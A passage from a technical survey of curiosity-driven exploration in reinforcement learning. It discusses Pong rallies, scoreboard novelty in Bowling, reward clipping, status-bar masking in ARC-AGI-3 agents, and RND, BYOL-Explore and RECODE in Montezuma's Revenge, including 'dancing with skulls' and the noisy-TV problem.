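An explicit reward for cooperation leads to the same behaviour. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents on Pong and varied how the game rewarded them. The agents learned to score efficiently when the rewards were competitive, and to keep the ball in play for as long as possible when the rewards were collaborative. Observers therefore cannot tell from a long rally alone which reward produced it.

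The evidence that curiosity conflicts with winning in Pong comes from the match against the built-in opponent, where the agent could win but its score stopped rising. Two-player Pong also cannot show this conflict by itself, because one agent controls both paddles. It has no opponent to beat, so keeping the ball in play is a sensible way to play.

### Why a rally stays unpredictable

Curiosity encourages the agent to prolong a rally only while the rally gives more intrinsic reward than the pause in play. A forward model should predict rallies better as it trains on more of them, so one might expect this difference in reward to disappear.

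The incentive to keep the ball in play can persist partly because of how Burda and colleagues scale the reward. They divide it by a running estimate of how much the discounted sum of rewards varies. If training cut every prediction error to a hundredth of its earlier size, the scaling would eventually restore the rewards to roughly their old level. The rally therefore only has to stay less predictable than the pause, and there are several possible reasons why it might.

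True randomness is an unlikely explanation in Burda's version. The Atari console is deterministic, as the Farama Foundation's *Atari* documentation notes, so the same actions from the same starting state produce the same game. Researchers often add randomness with sticky actions, which sometimes repeat the previous action instead of the chosen one, but the two-player setup in *wrappers.py* does not use them. The agent chooses its moves partly at random, which makes the rallies more varied. This does not make the next screen random for the forward model, because the model receives the chosen action as an input, and in two-player Pong that action covers both paddles.

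Bai and colleagues name the opponent as a source of randomness in their two-player experiment because its policy changes during training. A changing opponent makes a player's earlier predictions unreliable, even on a deterministic console.

The reward could also persist because of model error. The network may be too simple to predict the ball exactly, or its training may lag behind the agent's play. As play improves, the ball reaches positions and follows paths that were rare in earlier games, and the model can't predict these until it has trained on examples of them.

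The game is also sensitive to small differences in where the ball meets the paddle, which affects the angle at which it leaves. Burda and colleagues shrink the Atari screen from 210 rows to 84, so each row of the agent's picture covers two and a half rows of the original. Two contacts that look almost identical in the smaller picture may send the ball in different directions. Bai and colleagues point out that Atari games in general are nearly deterministic but can look random to an agent that sees only a few recent frames.

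Small differences between two rallies also grow as play continues. If, for illustration, each paddle contact doubled the difference, a gap of a quarter of a pixel would grow to 32 pixels after seven contacts. The forward model predicts only one step ahead, so its errors don't compound like this. But because rallies that begin alike soon diverge, the model keeps receiving arrangements of ball and paddles that it has not trained on.

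Burda and colleagues say they did not observe the noisy-TV problem in their games. Yet if the rally keeps producing reward because the model cannot learn to predict it, the Pong agent is rewarded in much the same way as an agent watching static, except that it needs skill to keep the rally going.

The available comparisons provide only limited evidence. In Bai's 2020 experiment, an agent with a forward model built to represent several possible outcomes achieved long rallies sooner than an agent with a simpler model. This counts against the idea that rallies depend on a model that can only predict a single averaged outcome. Other kinds of model error could still explain the rallies, and the two agents also had different reward formulas.

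In *Dynamic Bottleneck for Robust Self-Supervised Exploration*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2021) covered parts of the Breakout screen with boxes of random noise. Neither of the two curious agents they compared learned to play. They suggest that the boxes hid the ball and therefore the information about how it moves. That may be right, but a player who can't see the ball can't return it, whatever the reward, so the failure does not show that the ball's movement was the source of the curiosity reward.

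Their result in Tennis, another Atari ball game, is more suggestive. An agent rewarded for information gain, meaning how much an experience would improve its model, did worse there than agents rewarded for prediction error. Bai and colleagues suggest this may be because prediction error rises when the ball moves faster or the agent hits it in a tricky direction. If so, prediction error can reward good shots directly. In Pong, the same preference would work against long rallies, because opponents are likely to miss tricky shots.

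Scores and game lengths can't show whether the forward model's prediction errors come from the model or from details the agent doesn't see. Researchers could test this more directly by holding the agent's policy fixed, continuing to train the forward model on its rallies, and measuring the error separately while the ball is in flight, when it hits a paddle, and after a point. If the error disappeared, the model had needed more examples. If it remained, they could give the model the console's full 128 bytes of memory. A drop in error would then suggest that the screen was missing details the model needed. Because the console is deterministic, any remaining error would come from the model or its training.

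## Scoreboards and counters: novelty in the display

Most video games show the score, the remaining lives or a timer on the same screen as the action. A forward model that predicts the screen has to predict these displays too, so they can affect a curious agent's reward even though nothing in its training links them to winning. In the Atari game Bowling, a flashing scoreboard may have led an agent to play well. In the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, a step counter can make a familiar position look new.

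### Strikes in Bowling

In Bowling, a player gets a strike by knocking down all ten pins with the first roll of a frame. OpenAI reported in 2018 that a purely curious agent played the game better than agents trained directly on the clipped score. OpenAI suggested that the scoreboard attracted the agent because its flashing after a strike is hard to predict.

If the agent was seeking the flashing scoreboard, it also served the game's objective, because it had to bowl strikes to see the flashing. But the reward did not measure how well the agent bowled, so it would have favoured missing every pin if the board had flashed after gutter balls instead.

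This explanation is a conjecture. OpenAI introduced it with "We think", gave no scores for Bowling, and described no test of the idea.

Under the more general rule in OpenAI's account, a change in score rewards a curious agent only if the game displays the score and the change is hard to predict. A hidden score adds nothing to the prediction error. A visible score that rises by one at regular intervals soon adds nothing either, because the forward model learns the pattern. The number of points doesn't matter in itself. Going from 99 to 100 can produce a larger error than going from 10 to 20, because it changes more of the display.

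The display can add more to the prediction error than the play does, because the error grows with the number of pixels the model gets wrong. As an invented example, suppose the model predicts raw pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. A flash that covers 400 pixels, each mispredicted by 0.5, adds 400 × 0.25 = 100 to the squared error. A ball that covers 10 pixels, mispredicted by the same amount, adds 2.5.

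Random features don't divide as neatly, but a large flash still changes the network's input far more than a small ball does. Inverse-dynamics features are less likely to capture the flash because it carries little information about the button the agent has just pressed.

The falling pins could also have supplied the reward. Suppose a pin falls with probability $q$, given the model's input from the screen. If a fallen pin counts as 1 and a standing pin as 0, the best prediction has an average squared error of $q(1-q)$. This is 0.25 when the pin falls half the time, 0.09 when it falls nine times in ten, and 0 when it always falls.

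If the agent's reward came from the pins, it would earn less as its strikes became reliable, and it might do better with rolls that had uncertain outcomes. If the reward came from the flash, the agent would keep earning more with each extra strike, as long as the flash stayed hard to predict. The agent's strike rate late in training would help distinguish the two explanations.

### What clipping does to a strike

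The clipped score may explain much of OpenAI's result. Researchers often clip Atari rewards because scores vary widely in size between games, which makes it hard to use the same training settings for all of them. The usual method reduces any reward above 1 to 1 and raises any reward below −1 to −1. A gain of ten points then gives the agent the same reward as a gain of one point.

Reward clipping matters in Bowling because a strike is worth ten points plus the pins from the next two rolls, so a perfect game scores 300. If the game adds the points for each frame in a single step, a player who knocks down one pin per frame and scores 10 points receives the same total clipped reward, 10, as a player who bowls a perfect game.

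Clipping could give the worse player a higher reward. If the game adds points after every roll, knocking down one pin with each of two rolls earns a clipped reward of 2. A strike uses only one roll and earns 1, plus any clipped reward for a bonus the game adds separately later. The exact effect depends on when the game updates its score, but an agent trained on the clipped score has little reason to aim for strikes.

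Clipping therefore probably handicapped the comparison agents, so the result doesn't show that curiosity is a better guide to bowling than the score. A fairer comparison would divide the score by a constant instead of clipping it, so that a strike would still be worth more than a single pin.

Researchers could test the scoreboard explanation by covering the scoreboard with a plain block, retraining the curious agent and checking whether it still learns to bowl strikes. If it does, the flashing is not necessary, and the pins are probably the source of the reward.

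Moving the flash from strikes to gutter balls would be a stricter test, because the agent could still find just as much flashing. An agent trained mainly by the flash should then learn to miss the pins.

### Score pixels in a learned reward

Research on reward learning shows that a score display can strongly affect a network's output. In reward learning, a network learns from examples or human judgements what reward to give, and an agent then trains on that reward. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained reward networks on Atari play by an expert policy. The training data included the true reward, which was 1 when the player scored and 0 otherwise. They then blurred different parts of the screen and measured how much the predicted reward changed.

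The network was most sensitive to the position of the ball in Breakout and to the score display in Seaquest, a submarine game. Michaud and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. Seaquest updates the displayed score in the same step that it gives the reward, so the network can predict the reward by detecting a change in the score pixels, without reading the digits. Breakout updates the display one step later, so the network has to rely on the ball and the bricks.

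When Michaud and colleagues removed the score from the screen, the Breakout network's predictions stayed the same, while the Seaquest network's became much noisier. They also trained agents for 10 million steps with and without the score displayed, using either the true reward or the learned one. The table gives each agent's true return.

| Game and display | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward |
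|---|---:|---:|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 |

In Seaquest, removing the display cut the return from the learned reward by 24% and the return from the true reward by 47%. The true reward had not changed, so the drop with the learned reward is not clear evidence of reliance on score pixels. Breakout returns also fell with both kinds of reward. Michaud and colleagues give a single figure for each condition with no measure of spread, so chance may account for some of the differences. The noisy predictions are better evidence of the Seaquest network's reliance on the display than the returns are.

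Given the drop with the true reward, a lower Bowling score after masking would not prove that the flashing had supplied the curiosity reward. Hiding the scoreboard might have made the agent play worse for other reasons. Researchers could reduce this problem by masking the scoreboard only in the images used to compute curiosity and still giving the policy the full screen.

Michaud and colleagues studied reward learning, not curiosity, and their networks learned from the game's true reward, which a purely curious agent never receives. The Seaquest result makes OpenAI's conjecture more plausible. It shows that score pixels are still present after the screen is shrunk to a small greyscale image and can dominate what a network computes from that image, though it doesn't show that they did so in Bowling.

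### ARC-AGI-3: exploring without instructions

A counter that falls by one every turn gives little lasting reward to an agent with a forward model, because the model can learn to predict it. The counter causes more trouble for an agent that treats every screen it hasn't seen before as a new state. Several agents that explore roughly this way have played ARC-AGI-3, a set of games designed to test how well a program copes with unfamiliar environments.

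*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, click on a cell, or both, depending on the game. It receives no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Completing a level is the only feedback, so the extrinsic reward is sparse.

The organisers held a preview competition in July and August 2025, with three public games for development and three hidden games for the final test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) gives the results below. The ranking depended on levels completed, whereas the percentage score compared the number of actions an agent took with the number people needed.

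| Agent | Method | Levels completed | Score | Actions |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| StochasticGoose | Predicts which actions change the frame | 18 | 12.58% | 255,964 |
| Blind Squirrel | Maps states and learns which actions lead to progress | 13 | 6.71% | 109,108 |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Maps states and seeks untested actions | 12 | 3.64% | 278,158 |
| Fluxonian | Language model that writes programs | 5 | 8.04% | 11,890 |

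StochasticGoose, from Tufa Labs, used a convolutional network, a type common in image processing, to predict which actions would change the frame. This let it concentrate on those actions instead of choosing at random. In the game vc33, it made nearly 350 clicks with no result before it learned which parts of the screen responded.

Seeking change is different from seeking prediction error. Suppose a button always turns the same square from red to blue and back. An agent rewarded for prediction error soon stops earning reward for pressing the button, but an agent that favours actions that change the frame can go on pressing it. StochasticGoose's method is closer to the part of the RIDE reward given for changing what is on the screen.

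Blind Squirrel built a graph of the frames it had seen and removed actions that led in loops or changed nothing. When it completed a level, it worked backwards through the graph, labelling each state with its distance from completion. It then trained a network on those labels to rank later actions. The ARC Prize Foundation describes both StochasticGoose and Blind Squirrel as informed search, in which the agent tries as many actions as it can to reach a winning combination by chance.

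### Why one agent masked the status bar

Explore It Till You Solve It, the entry by Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, did not require training a network. Their agent, described in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), divides each frame into patches of a single colour and sorts the patches by how likely they are to be buttons or other useful objects. It records each distinct frame as a point in a graph, with an arrow for every action that led from one frame to another.

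The agent first tries promising untested actions in the current state. If none remain, it takes the shortest known route to a state that still has some. Once no known state has any left, it moves on to less promising actions. This search for novelty uses no reward signal, and it works because the same action in the same state always has the same result in these games.

Every frame in the preview games included a status bar showing how many steps remained before the level restarted. Rudakov and colleagues programmed the agent to detect probable status bars and mask them before comparing frames. They report that this greatly reduced the number of states the agent treated as distinct.

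For example, suppose a level has 50 arrangements of objects and a counter with 100 values, so the agent could see up to 5,000 different frames. With four actions in each frame, it would have up to 20,000 combinations of frame and action to test, instead of 200 without the counter. The agent could also walk in a circle while the counter fell and arrive at what looked like a new state with all four actions untested.

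An agent that looks for changes in the frame has the same problem. If a counter changes every turn, even a useless click changes the screen, so the agent has to ignore the counter to learn which clicks matter. It is unclear from ARC Prize's summary whether StochasticGoose or Blind Squirrel masked the status bar, so the evidence that masking was needed comes from the graph-based agent.

Masking the step counter can also hide how many steps the player has left, which can change what a move does. In the game ls20, the second level introduces objects that refill the counter. Two frames may look identical after masking even though the player has 50 steps left in one and only one step left in the other. The same move could be harmless in the first case and restart the level in the second, so its result is no longer predictable from the masked frame.

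Lives raise a similar difficulty. When the ARC Prize Foundation mapped the first level of ls20, each state appeared three times because the player had three lives. The copies are partly justified, since losing the last life has different consequences from losing the first. A counter should be treated as part of the state only if it affects what the player ought to do next.

### How far the graph-based agent got

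Rudakov and colleagues later ran the agent five times, for up to eight hours each. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels across the six games, including 16 in the hidden games. It had completed only 12 of the hidden-game levels in the official competition, a difference the researchers attribute to a bug.

The agent failed to mark an action as tested if that action restarted the game. When such an action was the nearest one that appeared untested, the agent chose it, restarted, returned to the same place and chose it again. Because the action continued to appear untested, the agent could get stuck repeating it, much as a prediction-error agent can get stuck in front of random noise.

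In a shorter experiment, Rudakov and colleagues compared versions of the method with a limit of 4,000 actions per game. An agent acting at random solved 9 levels across the six games, and the complete method solved 19. The researchers added the division into patches, the preference for untested actions and the full graph one after another. They did not report a comparison with and without the status-bar mask, so these results don't show how many levels the masking added.

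Systematically visiting new states worked best when the buttons stood out visually and the number of states was manageable. In vc33, the agent solved the first two levels in medians of 9 and 7 steps. In ls20, it needed about 3,200 steps for the second level and never solved the third, by which point there were too many possible states to search.

Rudakov and colleagues also doubt that curiosity would reliably help in these games, because the most interesting states may have nothing to do with the goal. In Super Mario Bros., moving toward the end of the level usually reveals new scenery. But a designer who wants the player to infer an unfamiliar goal can put plenty of novelty in places that don't lead to it.

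The scoring rules later made exhaustive exploration much less useful. At the benchmark's full launch in March 2026, the score for a completed level was

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\; \frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

where $h$ is the number of actions in the human baseline and $a$ is the number the agent used. An agent that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline therefore earns 1% for the level. The official leaderboard also stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions, at which point completing the level would earn only 4%.

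The leaderboard's action cutoff is severe for a search that needs thousands of attempts. The ARC Prize Foundation says the sixth level of vc33 takes about 50 actions, but the graph-based agent needed a median of 69,000 in the runs that solved it. If the level was the same in both versions, the leaderboard would have stopped the agent after about 250 actions.

General models now lead on ARC-AGI-3, ahead of curiosity-driven agents. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's harness, the software connecting a model to the games, and 99.9% with OpenAI's. *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (TecStudio, 2026) reports 100% for a later version.

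Some agents built on language models still use some of the earlier exploration methods. ARC Prize awarded second place in its June 2026 milestone competition to Reki, an agent that gives images of the game to a vision-language model. Reki also tracks which kinds of object never respond to a click and stops clicking on them for the rest of the level.

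## Montezuma's Revenge: new rooms, spent keys and dancing with skulls

In the Atari platform game Montezuma's Revenge, the player searches an underground pyramid for keys, treasure and a way to the next level. Curiosity has led agents through most of the first level, even when they received no reward from the score, but it has seldom been enough for them to finish the level. It has also led agents to keep jumping over a skull once they ran out of points they knew how to get.

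### Twenty-four rooms and few points

The game has three levels of 24 rooms each, laid out as a pyramid. The player starts at the top and completes the level by reaching a room in a bottom corner. To get out of the first room, the player has to climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open one of two doors. Later rooms contain moving skulls, laser gates and bridges that disappear. Even a player who makes no mistakes can go hundreds of steps between rewards.

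DQN, the DeepMind algorithm that learned to play many Atari games from the screen, scored 0% of the human average of about 4,750 points on Montezuma's Revenge. OpenAI notes that this was the only game in the original DQN work with a score that low. According to Burda and colleagues in the RND paper, an agent that presses buttons at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. At 15 steps a second, finding the key takes hours of play and leaving the room takes days.

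Such odds are less of an obstacle for a program that plays for the equivalent of years. By 2018, several algorithms without special exploration methods were averaging about 2,500 points. A curious agent trained at that scale therefore has to score above 2,500, rather than just above zero, to show that curiosity helped.

### Fifteen rooms with pseudo-counts

The first big advance came from Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, who added a pseudo-count bonus to a variant of DQN. If $\hat N$ is the pseudo-count of the current screen, the bonus is

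$$r^i = \frac{0.05}{\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}}.$$

A screen with a pseudo-count of zero gives the agent a bonus of 0.5. The bonus drops to about 0.05 at a count of 1 and 0.005 at a count of 100, so nearly all of it comes from screens unlike any the agent has seen. The counts came from a crude density model that predicted each pixel from a few of its neighbours, using images of 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades of grey.

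After 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus had visited 15 rooms, while an agent without it had visited two. Bellemare and colleagues counted the rooms by reading the console's memory, which the agents could not see. The agent with the bonus had an average score of 2,461 after 50 million frames and 3,439 after 100 million, by which time one run was consistently scoring 6,600.

These agents also trained on the score, so the experiment shows the effect of adding curiosity to the score, not the effect of curiosity alone. The researchers had also changed DQN's learning targets to include the rewards the agent collected in the rest of the episode. Without that change, the curious agent still explored much more than the agent without a bonus, but it soon began to play worse because its network could not maintain accurate estimates of future reward.

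Bellemare and colleagues also found that the agent's score depended on how lost lives were treated. Researchers often end an episode when the agent loses a life, which helps in some Atari games. In a separate experiment with the A3C learning algorithm, the curious agent averaged 143 points with this life-loss signal and 1,127 without it. Bellemare and colleagues call the finding anecdotal, but an agent trained with the signal has good reason to avoid this game's many risky jumps.

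### RND without the score

Burda and colleagues trained agents without using the game's score. The only reward was the RND bonus, the error in copying a fixed random network's output. The agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms, and in one run they found 21.

The agents that explored best used a non-episodic return with a discount factor of 0.999. In four of the five runs with that setting, the best return was 6,700. That is well above the human average, although this sets an agent's best game against an average of human games. Agents whose return stopped at game over found fewer rooms and scored less, as we would expect from the example of Alice and the secret room.

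The curious agents scored points because the game puts locked doors between the player and new rooms. A key has little novelty itself, but it becomes valuable to a curious agent that has used one to open a door and found new rooms behind it. Training then makes every step on the way to those rooms more likely, including the detour to pick up the key. The game awards points for some of those steps, so the score rises as a by-product.

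The agents' score rose at first, but they did not keep it high. Burda and colleagues explain that an agent has no incentive to keep interacting with an object once the interaction becomes repetitive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rooms behind a door once earned a bonus of 10 and now earn 0.1, while a less familiar room elsewhere earns 1. The agent will leave the key where it is and go to the less familiar room. Its score falls by whatever the key and the door were worth, although it explores as well as before.

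This weakness is hard to see in Super Mario Bros. Mario has to cross the opening stretch of a level again to reach anything new, so curiosity keeps rewarding the same progress. In Montezuma's Revenge the rooms branch, so an agent can abandon a route that earns points for one that doesn't.

### BYOL-Explore

*BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) got further without the score by setting a harder prediction task. Its agent summarises the screens and actions so far in a list of numbers. From that summary, it predicts the features of each of the next eight screens, using the actions taken in between but not the screens.

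The features are learned, so the prediction target would normally shift during training. To keep it steady, the agent takes the target from a second copy of the feature network that changes slowly. Each update sets the copy's weights to 99% of their old values plus 1% of the values in the network being trained.

A screen's raw reward is the sum of the errors in all predictions of that screen, made from one to eight steps ahead. The agent then subtracts a running average and sets negative results to zero. It therefore earns a reward only for screens that were harder to predict than usual, and has no reason to collect many small surprises.

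Without the score, this agent visited more than 20 rooms on average over three runs, compared with 17 in the best published RND results. Guo and colleagues used an episodic return, the setting in which RND had performed worse. Their own version of RND visited fewer than 17 rooms under those conditions, but it matched the published figure when they gave the policy a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. Some of the gap between methods may therefore come from memory rather than the curiosity formula.

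BYOL-Explore's best average score during this training was 5,147, slightly above the human average. Guo and colleagues' version of RND reached 2,306. Their version of ICM, the method that had got Mario through a third of a level, reached 3.

BYOL-Explore reached 13,518 points when its reward included the game score. Removing the step that discards below-average surprises cut this to 5,093. Replacing the slowly changing prediction targets with fixed random ones cut it to 9. RND also uses fixed random targets and scores far higher, so such targets can work. They failed in this combination, where the agent had to predict them several steps ahead.

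### RND with the score

Burda and colleagues obtained their best-known results by training RND agents on the score as well as the bonus. They clipped each gain in score to 1 and gave the score twice the weight of the bonus. The main comparison used 128 copies of the game and almost 2 billion frames, about a year of continuous play. RND averaged 8,152 points at the end of training, while PPO, the same learning algorithm without the bonus, averaged 2,497.

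They report two other experiments with different amounts of play, and it is easy to confuse the numbers.

| Training | Copies of the game | Frames | Mean score | Best result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| PPO, score only | 128 | 2 billion | 2,497 | not given |
| RND and score, main comparison | 128 | 2 billion | 8,152 | not given |
| RND and score, larger scale | 1,024 | 16 billion | 10,070 | one run averaging 14,415 |
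| RND and score, longer training | 32 | 1.6 billion | 7,570 | one game of 17,500 |

The game that scored 17,500 is the one in which an agent passed the first level. It came from the experiment with the fewest copies and the lowest RND average. According to OpenAI, only one of the ten runs in that experiment passed the level, after finding all 24 rooms. The larger runs each found 20 to 22 rooms.

The averages also hide a lot of variation between runs. Burda and colleagues point out that results in this game depend heavily on a few discrete choices, such as whether the agent learns to go left or right from the first room. A few lucky runs can therefore raise the mean considerably.

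Training on both rewards keeps the agent's score from fading. According to OpenAI, curiosity leads the agent to new rooms and new ways of scoring, and the score then brings it back to those rooms later in training. The agent earns the same points for opening a door no matter how many times it has opened it before.

More exploration did not always bring more points. When Burda and colleagues switched the curiosity return from episodic to non-episodic and kept the score episodic, the agents found more rooms but their mean score was about the same. This change increased exploration less than it did when agents were trained without the score. The researchers think this is because the score helps preserve useful behaviour that a purely curious agent would drop.

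The return from the score itself has to be episodic, meaning it stops at game over. OpenAI's researchers accidentally filled an array with zeros, so the algorithm carried this return on past game over. They noticed the bug only because the agent's estimates of its future score rose and fell in a suspiciously regular cycle, and fixing it improved the agent's performance.

The type of curiosity mattered too. With the rest of the method unchanged, agents rewarded for errors in a forward dynamics model averaged 400 points. They scored this because they ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, where sticky actions made the next screen unpredictable.

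### Dancing with skulls

Burda and colleagues noticed that after an RND agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it would often start interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped in between laser gates, and got on and off the disappearing bridges. The researchers call this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!, another Atari platform game.

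The timing helps explain why the agent accepts the danger. The researchers judged that it had run out of reliable points from its own estimate of its future score. When that estimate is close to zero, the agent loses almost no expected score by dying. The curiosity return continues past game over, so the only penalty there is being sent back to familiar rooms. A small difference in bonus between the skull and a safe ledge is then enough to determine what the agent does.

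Burda and colleagues tentatively suggest that the bonus is higher near hazards because dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. An agent can stand on a ledge for thousands of steps, but it is in the air directly above a skull for only a moment, and many of its attempts end in death just before or after that.

Their graph of the bonus during one episode fits this account. The agent passes through 17 rooms and picks up the torch. Of the spikes that the researchers label, eight mark narrow escapes from an enemy, four the loss of a life, three difficult obstacles and only two the agent picking something up. The largest spike is for the torch, which the agent had never touched before.

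If this explanation is right, the dance should eventually stop. As the agent keeps dancing with a skull, those states become common, the predictor trains on them, and the bonus should fall. The dance might last because the training setup slows that decline. Burda and colleagues train the predictor on only a quarter of the agent's experience in the 128-copy setup. They also rescale the bonus, so a small difference between the skull and the ledge can still influence the agent, as can happen with rallies in Pong.

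Movement could also explain the dance. Moving skulls, laser gates that switch on and off, and vanishing bridges all change the picture on their own. If the player can stand in 40 places, an empty room has 40 different pictures, but a room with a skull that can also be in 40 places has up to 1,600. The predictor needs far more examples to learn them all, even if the skull is harmless.

Researchers could test whether rarity or movement causes the dance by making the skull harmless without changing how it looks or moves. The agent could then stay near the skull indefinitely, so those states would soon become common. The dance should fade faster than it does with a deadly skull if rarity caused it, but continue if movement did. Researchers could also run the opposite test, using a hazard that is deadly but doesn't move.

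A simpler check, similar to the fixed-policy test for Pong, would compare the bonus near the skull with the bonus on safe ledges that the agent has visited equally often. If the bonus stayed higher near the skull, rarity alone would not explain it. Burda and colleagues describe the dance from watching the agents and report no such measurements.

An agent that spends the rest of the game dancing beside a skull has no time left to look for rooms it has never seen, since each game in these experiments lasted at most 18,000 frames, or five minutes. The dance does not lower the score, because the agent has already collected the points it can get.

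### Four keys and six doors

The level has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. The room that completes the level lies behind two doors, so the player has to reach those doors with two keys.

The player must use one of the four keys to leave the first room and save two for the end, which leaves only one for all the doors in between. Those doors are easier to find, and opening one earns an immediate reward.

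In this case the score favours the wrong choice. Four keys open four doors whichever doors the player chooses, and clipping makes every door worth the same, so an agent that saves its keys earns the same points from doors overall, only later. Suppose the final doors are 500 steps further on. With the score's discount factor of 0.999, a door worth 1 now is worth 0.61 from that distance. If the agent also has an even chance of dying on the way, the saved key is worth about 0.3, so an agent that maximises the score will open the nearest door.

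Curiosity would have to make up the difference, which is hard in RND because it discounts future bonuses steeply. Burda and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 for the bonus, so a discovery 500 steps away counts for 0.7% of its full value. Even a room with a bonus of 50 adds only about 0.3 to the value of keeping the key. Raising the bonus's discount factor to 0.999 would let the agent look further ahead, but when the researchers tried this in agents that also trained on the score, performance got worse.

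The agent also cannot value the final room until it has seen it. A player carrying two keys looks slightly different on the screen from a player carrying one, and that small novelty is the only immediate reward for saving a key. Burda and colleagues conclude from watching their agents that this incentive is too small and that the agents rarely find the right strategy. Consistent with this, OpenAI says that its best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms and passed the level only when it found the other two.

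Burda and colleagues describe the difference as one between local and global exploration. Local exploration means trying out short-term decisions, such as whether to touch an object or avoid it. The agent learns the consequences within a few steps, and RND handles this well. Global exploration requires coordinated decisions over a long stretch of play. For example, leaving a door closed helps only if the agent also leaves another one closed, survives the journey and finds the right room. The researchers say that their method cannot explore in this way.

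The key problem and the skull dance are different kinds of failure. In the skull dance, the bonus draws the agent towards something useless, while at the doors it favours the right choice but is too weak to outweigh the score.

### Later systems

Later researchers have mostly kept the reward for novelty and given the agent a better memory. A bonus that depends on a trained network can cause detachment, in which the agent loses track of promising places (Saade, Kapturowski and colleagues, 2023, *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration*). The agent might explore half of a corridor, wander off and use up the novelty of the route back, which leaves nothing to lead it to the unexplored half.

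Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids this by keeping a list of varied states and returning to them before exploring further. Guo and colleagues class it with methods in which the agent sets its own goals, rather than with methods that reward curiosity. They point out that someone has to adjust the list for each environment.

Agent57, a DeepMind system from 2020, uses novelty rewards. It builds on an earlier agent, Never Give Up, which combines two measures of novelty. The first compares the current screen with earlier ones from the same episode and resets when a new episode begins. The second, RND, measures novelty over the whole of training. Agent57 adds a procedure that tries different mixtures of long-term and short-term rewards and favours those that work.

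Saade and colleagues replaced the two measures with a single method, RECODE, which keeps up to 50,000 clusters of similar screens and a visit count for each. When the agent sees a new screen, RECODE adds up the counts of nearby clusters, giving more weight to closer ones, and sets a reward that falls with the square root of the total. If a screen is far from every cluster, it has a 5% chance of replacing an existing cluster, usually one with a low count. A screen seen only once therefore rarely gets a cluster, while a new room that the agent visits repeatedly soon gets several.

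In Montezuma's Revenge, most of RECODE's clusters dated back hundreds of episodes. That long memory seems necessary, because the same agent could not solve the game when Saade and colleagues gave it only a measure of novelty within the episode. In Super Mario Bros., by contrast, rewards for novelty within the episode did best. One likely reason for the difference is that an agent whose memory resets each episode can keep earning the same bonus by revisiting places it already knows, which leads towards the flag in Mario but not to undiscovered rooms in Montezuma's Revenge.

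RECODE performed better than humans on all eight hard Atari games in the study, including Montezuma's Revenge. Saade and colleagues tested their agents without sticky actions, unlike Burda and colleagues, so the game was more predictable.

Researchers were still using Montezuma's Revenge to test new forms of curiosity in 2025. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* reports that an agent rewarded for learning progress reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while the methods it was compared with needed more than 40 million. This reward declined as the agent learned the rooms within reach. It rose sharply at around 20 million steps, when the agent entered a new region, and then guided the agent to states that earned points.

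*GameBoyWorlds* (2026) moves to larger games and rewards an agent for screens that differ from every screen in a store of past ones. It trains many agents in each round and adds the most successful agents' screens to the store, so agents in the next round earn less for finding the same things. Like Go-Explore, it keeps a record of past discoveries outside the agent's network, but it still uses novelty as the reward.

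## Random noise: the television in the maze and the doorway in Montezuma's Revenge

The forward-dynamics agent that averaged 400 points in Montezuma's Revenge spent its time walking back and forth between two rooms it already knew, an example of the noisy-TV problem. Two months before that result, the same research group had not yet noticed the problem in any game, so it had to build a maze containing a television to demonstrate it. Other researchers have since designed rewards meant to ignore noise, with mixed success.

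### Why a perfect model still gets surprised

Suppose an agent's reward is its surprise, −log p, where p is the probability that its model gave to the screen that actually came next. Suppose also that the model is perfect, so p is the true probability. The average reward for taking action $a$ at screen $x$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r^i] = -\sum_{x'} p(x' \mid x, a)\,\log p(x' \mid x, a),$$

where the sum runs over every screen $x'$ that could follow. This quantity is the entropy of the transition, a measure of how random it is. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues conclude that the agent will seek out the transitions with the highest entropy.

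A transition with only one possible outcome has an entropy of 0. A fair coin has 1 bit, a die about 2.6 bits, and a television that picks at random from 1,000 channels about 10 bits. A curious agent with a perfect model would choose the television over the die and the die over the coin, and it would get no curiosity reward from a deterministic game, however large. More training makes the problem worse, because it removes the surprises that the model can learn to predict and leaves the random ones.

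Most of the agents described so far use squared error instead of surprise. With a perfect model, the remaining error is the variance of the possible outcomes. Unlike entropy, which depends only on the probabilities, variance also grows with the size of the change on the screen, as with the flashing scoreboard in Bowling.

The other lasting sources of prediction error described earlier, such as a weak model, can set the same trap in a deterministic game.

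In *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) trace the problem to two early papers on curious agents, both published by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. One used prediction error directly as the reward, which soon caused problems in random environments. The other proposed rewarding the agent for reducing its prediction error over time, which is the idea behind learning progress.

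### The television in the maze

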